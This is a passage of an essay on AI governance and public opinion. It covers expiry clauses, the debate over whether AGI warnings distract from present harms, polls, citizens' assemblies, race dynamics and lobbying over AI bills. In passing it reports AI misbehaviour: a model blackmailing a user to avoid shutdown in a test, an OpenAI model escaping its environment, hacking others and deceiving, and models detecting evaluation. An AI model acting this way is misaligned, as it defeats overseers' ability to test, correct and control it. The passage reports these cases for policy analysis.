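Capability-based triggers are the most direct answer to compute thresholds going out of date, because a dangerous ability still counts however little computation it comes to require. Trump's order of June 2026 uses one, with a classified test of hacking skill. But a regulator can apply such a trigger only once there is a model to test, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. Companies may also decide that a rule doesn't apply to them. The California working group cites an earlier New York AI rule that let companies judge this for themselves, and as a result hardly any complied. The most workable arrangement is probably to use computation to decide which companies must submit to outside tests, and the test results to decide what else they must do.

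Expiry dates are the bluntest remedy. A law that ends after three or five years can't stay in force merely because nobody repeals it. But legislators don't necessarily use the deadline to reconsider the law. Congress gave several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date and then made most of them permanent. It let the 1994 ban on assault weapons lapse after ten years, when a different party controlled Congress. An expiry date would suit a threshold or a list of traits better than it would suit the agency that maintains them, since an agency that might close in three years will have trouble hiring experts.

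Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the pause on advanced AI would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, not on a fixed date. A president who liked the pause could prolong it for years by leaving a few posts empty.

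## How the public responds to warnings about AGI

In June 2023, a month after the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the question had reached the White House and Downing Street, and that some critics thought it was getting too much attention. Critics have since repeated the claim that such warnings distract from present risks, often without saying what the warnings take away or who loses it.

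### What the distraction claim says

The claim is that, because some people warn about AGI, the harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring decisions and deepfakes, get less public concern, news coverage, funding or legislators' time than they otherwise would. Evidence about one of these doesn't settle whether the others have fallen, since voters might worry about bias as much as ever while their parliament stops holding hearings on it.

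Someone who starts to fear rogue AI can still worry about losing their job. But news programmes have limited airtime, foundations have limited budgets, and parliamentary committees can hold only so many hearings. Warnings about AGI are therefore less likely to distract the public from other AI problems than to distract these institutions, but researchers have tested for distraction best among the public.

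*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a common version of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. According to this argument, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and each of these draws attention away from present harms. Every step needs its own evidence. Executives might dominate policy discussions because they run very large companies, and they might do so without reducing attention to bias. The charge that companies use the warnings as publicity is separate, since publicity can work without distracting anyone.

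### Three experiments on public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each person took part in only one experiment.

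In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated possible effects of AI. In the first study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each effect. In the second, they rated how likely each effect was within ten years and how much impact it would have if it happened. In the third, they rated all three.

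The headlines about existential risk did change minds about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The same headlines had these effects on ratings of present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
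| AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce some striking results by chance. After they adjusted for this, only the rise of 0.18 in February was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 in May just missed the usual cutoff of 0.05, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051.

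That fall is the only one of the seven results that supports the distraction claim, and it is easy to miss because the paper's title is so definite. In May, people who had read about existential risk seemed to think present harms would matter somewhat less. But when the researchers asked again in June, with more participants, they found a slight rise. The June result would be surprising if the headlines lowered the rating by more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. People still rated present harms as more likely than an existential catastrophe, and as about equally serious if they happened.

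Hoes's own claim was more cautious than the title. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said only that debate about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

The experiments can't show what years of warnings do, because participants read five headlines and then answered questions. They also can't show what happens when stories compete for space. The control group read nothing, so the headlines about existential risk didn't replace anything, but in a newspaper they might replace a story about bias. Participants could also rate every danger highly, while an official with a limited budget can't make every danger a priority.

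The participants also came from only two countries, both rich. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that people in poorer countries have the most to lose if wealthy countries treat extinction as the most important risk, and gives misinformation in Kenya as an example. No one can tell from an American sample whether that is happening.

Some critics have given up the distraction claim anyway. Arvind Narayanan, who now argues alongside Kapoor that institutions set the pace of AI's effects, responded to the paper by admitting that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. In an explanation quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he distinguished the opinions of individuals, which the paper studied, from the coalitions that lobby governments. He thought the evidence had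 gone against the claim for both. Since 2023, he said, people working on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

The post argues that any damage came from disputes over AI ethics, which made "safety" a word that officials in Washington disliked. Hoes and Gilardi's finding is not evidence for or against that claim, since it covers only how warnings about existential risk affect concern about present harms.

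### Attention, money and legislators' time after 2023

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked at worldwide Google searches between 2021 and 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked around the statement of May 2023 but stayed extremely low, and the Bletchley summit made little difference. By contrast, searches for "AI suicide" jumped sharply in August 2025, after news reports about the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time.

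So few people looked up warnings about extinction that the warnings seem unlikely to have distracted the public from present harms. But searches are only a rough measure of what newspapers print, and they don't show which stories editors turned down.

Some organisations that work on the present harms of AI received more money after the warnings of spring 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, about $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, the foundation gave it $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for AI work that would include protecting rights and workers.

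Policymakers also kept working on present harms. Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, privacy, fraud and jobs as well as the most powerful models. In September 2026 the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a full report on harms such as sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for discipline without good cause.

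That report also contains some of the best evidence for distraction. The committee found that the British government had taken important steps on some risks, especially to national security, while the law on everyday harms was "patchy and confused" and no single body coordinated it. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias. In Europe, the duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule, while the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. In both cases, officials acted faster on the most capable models than on everyday uses of AI.

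Supporters of the distraction claim can fairly point to this pattern, but it has other explanations that have little to do with AGI. The British government decided in March 2023 to leave AI to its existing regulators, before the extinction statement came out or a summit was planned. In Europe, companies had lobbied for a delay, and the technical standards they needed weren't ready.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The review treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. They will be hard to answer because ChatGPT made every AI-related subject more prominent at once. Spending on present harms could have risen since 2023 and still be lower than it would have been without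 the warnings. The available evidence suggests that attention and resources for present harms did not fall in absolute terms, but they may have grown less than they should have in Britain and perhaps elsewhere.

### Which warnings move people

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know why warnings about extinction had moved so few people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

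Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children also did well, and their results varied least with wording. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second-last in most groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages reliably because it prevents people from rating everything highly, and each message appeared about 3,500 times in the test. But a message that comes last can still persuade people. The test also relied on people's own reports of what would make them act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, and tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. Three sentences also can't represent every possible warning about extinction. In the mental health category, one badly chosen message about an AI therapist lowered the average.

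The researchers work for the campaign agency Blue State, the policy think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI's risks. They wanted to find out how to mobilise people, and their results support the kind of campaign such organisations run. But they take extinction seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want such warnings to fail.

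Researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers outside their own experience. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers concede that they inferred them from other topics and haven't tested them on AI.

They recommend campaigning on jobs and children, then directing the resulting pressure towards measures that also reduce catastrophic risk, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They admit such a campaign could end up achieving something much smaller, such as age limits on chatbots. It could also look manipulative if voters found out campaigners had talked about children mainly because they were worried about extinction.

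By the following summer, people found warnings about catastrophe easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups where conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script about AI's risks. In July, the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By August, the full story had come out about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. When the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with this story, catastrophic risk no longer sounded like scaremongering to participants. Most hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

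The researchers also changed other parts of the script, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment, and focus groups are too small to represent a country. Still, the result fits Leicht's view that proposals about superintelligence will sound absurd until people can see what the technology does, except that one frightening incident was enough, even without AGI. It also suggests that endorsements from company leaders, which campaigners had prized since 2023, persuaded people less than a single documented failure did.

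In the July round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies in the final script included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". Advocates may therefore not need to persuade people that AGI might destroy humanity to win their support for measures like these. The White House made a similar argument in 2016, when it said that the right policies were almost the same whether or not AGI posed this danger. Persuading people of the danger would matter more for a measure that required large sacrifices, such as a long pause.

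### What the polls ask

Most Americans want more caution with advanced AI, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (autumn 2025) reported a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. Before answering, respondents read a definition of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within "months or even weeks", and that supporters promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. 64% said either that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI or that developers should first confirm that they could control it and make it safe, though only 30% chose "never".

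The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, just before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. The institute had respondents choose between pairs of policies, and the results varied greatly with the alternative offered. Several other polls followed that autumn. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes one of voters just before the midterm elections.

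| Source | What people were judging | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only once it is controllable and safe |
| AI Policy Institute | "Don't build AI smarter than humans until companies can show control" (paraphrased) | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
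| AI Policy Institute | A ban on AI more powerful than today's, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Ortutay and Sanders | The speed of AI's development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Mousicos | Companies building superintelligent AI | Over half opposed |

A senator who wants to ban superintelligence could truthfully say that 63% of voters prefer a ban on more powerful AI, while an opponent could truthfully cite 21%. Most of the 63% seem to have been rejecting the option of having no rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

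The 82% is probably a little too high. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, and hardly anyone will say that companies should build something they can't control. Disagreements about AGI policy are mostly about what would count as control and who should judge it, and the question left that out.

Campaigners can overstate the results of even a good poll. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure seems to come from counting everyone as opposed except the 5% who supported fast, unregulated development. But 16% of respondents wanted superhuman AI to be developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Tegmark's 95% must therefore include at least 11% of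 adults who were content with something like the present arrangement.

Some respondents also seem to have misunderstood the survey. While 66% called humanity's potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, 23% called it a bad reason. A few people may really hold that view, but it's more likely that many chose "bad" in reaction to the word "extinction".

It is also hard to tell from polls how much people care. Trippenbach and colleagues report that AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem in a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries. That may be changing, since Ortutay and Sanders write that data centres had become prominent in major American races by October 2026. About eight in ten adults in their poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said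 the same about protecting workers. People held both concerns, as Hoes and Gilardi would have expected.

### Forty people in Lausanne

A citizens' assembly is meant to show what people would think about a subject after learning more about it than poll respondents have. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, give them time with experts, and ask them to agree on proposals.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held with the University of Geneva in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing and able to give up two weekends. The organisers chose 40 of the 177 by a lottery weighted so that the group would resemble the region in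 age, sex, education and political views.

The lottery corrected some of the imbalance among the volunteers. About 49% of them had a university-level education, compared with 37.5% of the final group. The lottery couldn't correct for interest in the subject, because only about one in forty of those invited had volunteered.

The participants spent the first day learning about AI and agreeing on rules for discussion. They then chose the issues that mattered most to them and wrote 20 proposals under five headings: the role of the state, access and education, work, labelling and copyright, and responsible practices. They wanted a federal AI office, long-term public money for research, help for people changing careers, and labels for work made by humans.

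Among questionnaire respondents, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, more than were worried about losing jobs (59%) or about biased decisions (50%). Even so, loss of control wasn't one of the headings, though the participants addressed it in general terms. They summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master" and called for limits on the decisions that AI systems can make by themselves. They also thought AI might be developing too fast for politics to keep up.

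The gap may be partly because people find it easier to write a proposal about retraining than about superintelligence. The organisers also asked a broad question and allowed only four days, while the Cambridge review board on gene splicing had several months and a much narrower question.

No government seems to have acted on the Swiss proposals. The university decided to hold the assembly, so nobody in power had promised to respond. Assemblies have led to changes in the law when politicians set up a process for deciding on their proposals. Ireland's parliament set up an assembly in 2016 that recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. Even a promise may not be enough. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", but then dropped or weakened many of them.

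Other exercises have dealt with topics further from AGI. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* had 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discuss Colorado's AI law, which deals with algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The next month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum described by Stanford FSI, the university's institute for international studies. Six companies took part, including Meta and Microsoft. Companies can use such a forum to learn how customers want a product to behave, but they are unlikely to ask customers whether to build it.

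### An assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose a global citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The assembly would be independent of companies and governments.

Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, the more common comparison, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, hunters who work together can catch a stag, which feeds everyone for days. If one of them runs off after a hare, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag and chases a hare only after losing faith in the rest. If that describes the AI race, companies and countries need a way to check on one another and a witness they all trust, rather than a world government to force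 them to slow down.

This is right only if everyone prefers a shared slowdown to winning. A government that expects the first superintelligence to give it a lasting advantage over its rivals might prefer to race even if it were certain they would hold back, and then the prisoner's dilemma fits better. An assembly might also have trouble serving as the witness. Randomly chosen citizens would be more independent than evaluators paid by companies, but they would need those evaluators, or others like them, to find out what was happening inside a laboratory.

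In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) favours assemblies but accepts that they suit disputes about AI over values better than those over facts, because a lay group has no special disadvantage in deciding what matters.

### What the public can settle

How much risk is acceptable is a question of values, on which experts have no special authority and may disagree with the public. In AAAI's survey, 70% of respondents opposed halting AGI research until it was fully safe, whereas nearly two-thirds of the adults surveyed by Bryson Gillette supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. The questions weren't identical, but the gap is too wide for a government to assume that a panel of AI researchers shares the public's view.

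The public can also notice things specialists overlook, as Cambridge residents did when they asked about leaking sewers. Public pressure can make politicians act, as it seems to have done with Trump in the autumn of 2026.

The public is a poor source of forecasts, however. Todd found that it was among the groups that most underestimated recent progress in AI. Majority support for a policy also doesn't make it workable. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, but the question didn't define the term. The institute describes several possibilities, including controls on specialised chips, cutting off customers' access to a model, and cutting power to a data centre. None of these would reliably stop a model that somebody had already copied elsewhere. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, included a shutdown requirement, but the law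 that followed it did not.

Respondents mostly wanted experts in charge. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the leading answers were scientific organisations and government regulators, ahead of technology companies. In Switzerland, 57% had high trust in universities to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. An assembly could decide how many years of delay to accept for a lower chance of catastrophe, but somebody else would have to tell it how much each year of delay would lower that chance.

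## How warnings feed hype, racing and distrust

Many of the people who know most about how fast AI is improving work for companies trying to build AGI, and some of them warn that it could kill everyone. Critics suspect that these warnings help the companies more than they restrain them. They argue that talk of danger attracts founders and investors, pushes governments to race, and gives companies influence over the rules. They also argue that when predictions fail, people learn to ignore later warnings.

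Drexler had similar trouble when grey goo came to dominate the nanotechnology debate. Hoes and Gilardi's distraction experiments don't help much in judging these arguments, because they measured how worried people feel, and the arguments are mostly about what companies and governments do.

### Companies that grew out of the warnings

Someone who reads that superhuman AI would be dangerous also reads that it is possible. Some readers conclude that somebody will build it anyway, that it matters enormously who does, and that they would be more careful than whoever else might build it. They then seek funding from people who have read the same warnings.

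The founders of three leading AI companies reasoned roughly this way. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in a 2011 interview that AI was "my number 1 risk for this century". He and Hassabis met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by the institute now called MIRI. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had come to fear AI from reading MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, also invested. So did Elon Musk, who said in 2014 that he wanted to keep an eye on the technology and wasn't looking for a return.

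By 2015 Google owned DeepMind. That May, Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December, and the email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was teasing a critic, but his claim is consistent with the other evidence.

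In 2021, seven former OpenAI employees started Anthropic as a rival to OpenAI, much as OpenAI's founders had started a rival to Google. They left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Some of Nolan's sources said personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei also played a part. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and Tallinn led the first large round of investment.

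This is strong evidence that warnings influenced who founded and funded these companies. It's harder to say how much sooner AGI will arrive as a result. Google, Facebook and Baidu were already spending heavily on neural networks by the time OpenAI existed, for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. But OpenAI released ChatGPT, which started the commercial race, and several of Anthropic's founders had worked on the model behind its predecessors. The warnings may have brought AGI forward by some years, but they also produced much of the research on controlling it, and nobody has a good way to weigh these effects against each other.

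Whatever damage early warnings about AGI did has mostly happened already. Every large technology company and government now knows about AGI, so the origins of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are a poor reason to keep quiet in 2026. Those origins give people who warn about other undeveloped technologies more reason to think about who is listening.

### Danger as advertising

Some critics also say companies still use alarming findings to sell their products. Vermes (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, accuses Anthropic of turning its models' bad behaviour into "fresh hype". Her examples are a test in which Claude blackmailed a user who threatened to shut it down, and the announcement of Mythos's skill at hacking. When Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers in January, Quartz said it also read as a "positioning statement".

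Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its registration statement contained more than 90 pages of risks, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. The company then raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale ever, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*. The warnings evidently didn't put investors off, but US law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and the sale doesn't show whether anyone bought shares because of the warnings rather than in spite of them.

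Anthropic's direct statements to investors are more revealing. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes a leaked 2023 pitch that offered investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". That same year, Anthropic publicly warned that using advanced AI to do AI research could make catastrophic risks arrive faster. Both statements describe the same ability. Such warnings can work as advertising even when they are sincere, because any honest account of why the technology is dangerous also explains why it might be valuable.

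The usual reply is that no sensible company would advertise this way. Airlines don't sell tickets by talking about crashes, and a company that wanted only to impress customers could boast about its model's abilities without mentioning extinction. The warnings have also caused political trouble for Anthropic. The company told investors in its IPO filing that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The backlash had already begun by then, as Trump had lashed out at the company in September, according to Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*.

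This reply counts against the idea that the warnings are only marketing, but it doesn't rule out marketing as one motive, since a company can lose favour with one president and still attract engineers who want to work on something momentous. A company's motive is also weak evidence of whether its warning is true. Vermes treated the claims about Mythos as hype in May, and in June the Commerce Department took a later version off the market. Outside testing, rather than argument about sincerity, can settle a dispute of that kind.

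### Talk of an AI race

If AGI would give its owner power over everyone else, people have reason both to fear it and to build it first. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race was dangerous even if nobody was racing yet. They warned that it could hand AI policy to security officials, cut short the slow public discussion the subject needs, and start the race it described. A real race would tempt developers to skimp on safety, could end in conflict, and might make the winner too powerful. They wanted people to talk about AI as a shared project instead.

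In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the temptation to skimp on safety. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. If it wins, its AI is safe with probability s, but equal increases in s slow the team by equal amounts. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival.

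If two teams both know that one is ahead by Δ, and the leader chooses safety s, the other can overtake only by going below s − Δ. That is worth doing if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which means s is greater than Δ ÷ e. So the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ ÷ e without making it worthwhile for the other team to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 70%. If each side thinks the other's victory would be only half as bad as a disaster (e = 0.5), it falls to 40%.

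Talk of decisive advantage makes losing the race look worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this raises e, the enmity between teams, which is enough to make everybody less safe. They also found that teams can take larger risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, which is a reason against having AI companies publish everything.

There is some evidence that governments respond as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay warning that AGI was close and that China must not get it first. Five months later, a commission that advises the US Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its top recommendation. The timing suggests a connection, but it doesn't show that the commissioners took the idea from him. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025),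 Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that the Chinese government was racing for AGI.

The original Manhattan Project is an uncomfortable precedent. It grew out of a 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Germany never came close, and Allied investigators had good evidence of this by the end of 1944, but the project carried on. Still, Szilard couldn't have known this in 1939, and it would have been reckless to assume that the Germans would fail.

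But countries don't seem to need warnings about AGI to race. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricted exports of AI chips in 2022 mainly because of their military uses. Trump wants America to stay ahead even though he calls the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. If fear of AGI were driving the race, politicians who dismiss that fear ought to be the least eager to compete.

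It also matters which warning people hear. The warning that whoever builds AGI first will dominate gives rivals a reason to hurry, while the warning that whoever builds it first may lose control of it gives them a reason to slow down together, since the winner would suffer too. Warnings of the second kind helped bring American and Chinese officials to the same summit at Bletchley. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories say that because of competitive pressure, no company or country will slow down alone. Aschenbrenner's essay contained both warnings, but a reader inclined to race can easily remember only the one about dominance.

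### Who gets to write the rules

Legislators who have just heard that AGI is coming tend to ask the people building it what to do. Those developers then help decide what counts as a danger, and they may choose a definition that doesn't cover their ordinary business.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a theoretical version of this argument. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so nobody can check it and investors keep paying. Venture capitalists who fund projects that claim to protect humanity's future can also present themselves as its guardians, which makes elected governments look slow and unnecessary. The paper is useful on how company leaders talk, but it doesn't trace any particular law to that talk. Its point about indefinite dates is also outdated,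 because forecasters now name 2027 or 2028, which can be checked fairly soon.

Eryk Salvaggio co-wrote the 2025 paper against treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of AI research, and he goes through its six "traps" in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025). The most relevant trap here is normalised exclusion. Labour unions, for example, have had very little say in the discussion, even though AGI companies mostly mean to transform work. Another is "generality debt", in which people put off hard decisions because AGI will supposedly take care of them. His example is using ever more energy in the hope that AGI will solve climate change.

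Salvaggio relies on AAAI's survey result about scaling, which is a much weaker reason for calm now than it was in March 2025. The point about unions is stronger if AGI is near.

A forum post, *AGI Hype*, sets out the companies' incentives more simply:

| | Rules aim at existing AI | Rules aim at AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | Society is unprepared; effect on companies unclear | Rules may help; effect on companies unclear |
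| AGI doesn't arrive | Rules limit companies' power | Companies profit with few limits |

The argument is that companies should, on balance, encourage rules written for AGI, because they do much better under those rules if AGI doesn't arrive, and nobody can say which rules would suit them if it does. This assumes that rules for AGI take the place of rules for existing AI, but legislators in California and Europe have worked on both. One commenter also objected that the hype doesn't make AGI any less likely. The author agreed, and asked only that people base their views on AGI on research across the field rather than on whatever Sam Altman says. That advice is sensible, but people who follow it could still have plenty of reason to worry about AGI.

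### Two accusations that point in opposite directions

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups, as 404 Media reported. He meant that the company was frightening legislators into passing strict rules that only large companies could afford to follow. Critics such as Belsunces Gonçalves think that companies use warnings to avoid strict rules. Both sides can call this capture, but Sacks's view implies that the companies lobby for strict rules, while the other critics' view implies that they lobby against them.

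AI companies have mostly lobbied against proposed regulations. In 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and about a week later he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, though he soon took that back. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but only after legislators had removed provisions it disliked.

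This is a good answer to Sacks, and defenders of the companies often use it, but it doesn't answer the other critics, who expected companies to talk about catastrophe in general terms while resisting specific binding measures. The best evidence on the companies' side is SB 53. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing the bill when regulation was unpopular, and that the company had argued for a stronger version.

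In October 2026, *Politico* obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The bill would also override some state laws.

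Anthropic has long argued that a leading developer gains influence in Washington and can use it to push for adequate rules, Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. He writes that the company used that influence to propose a bill much weaker than one already before Congress, and that its bill would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered that the draft put into legislative form proposals the company had made publicly for months, and left out some of what it wanted. Amodei's ideas about slowing development were too new to put into legal language, according to the statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, Stanciuc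 (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

There's a reasonable case for a high threshold, since a clear legal test would make interventions like the Commerce Department's in June harder to abuse. But the company drafting the rule on when the government may take products away had just lost its own products to the government. Its interest may overlap with the public's here, but it shouldn't be the one to judge by how much.

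### False alarms

People may stop heeding warnings after several false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past tornado warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. So false alarms do weaken later warnings, at least where people hear warnings often and have to decide quickly.

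For AGI, the clearest evidence comes from August 2025, when Sacks, a senior official, cited a missed prediction as a reason to discount the danger. After OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people, he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said doomers had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the rest far behind, whereas the leading models were close together. But Sacks had disliked AI regulation before that, so the missed prediction may have given him an argument without changing his mind. When he attacked Anthropic two months later, he complained of fear-mongering, not failed forecasts.

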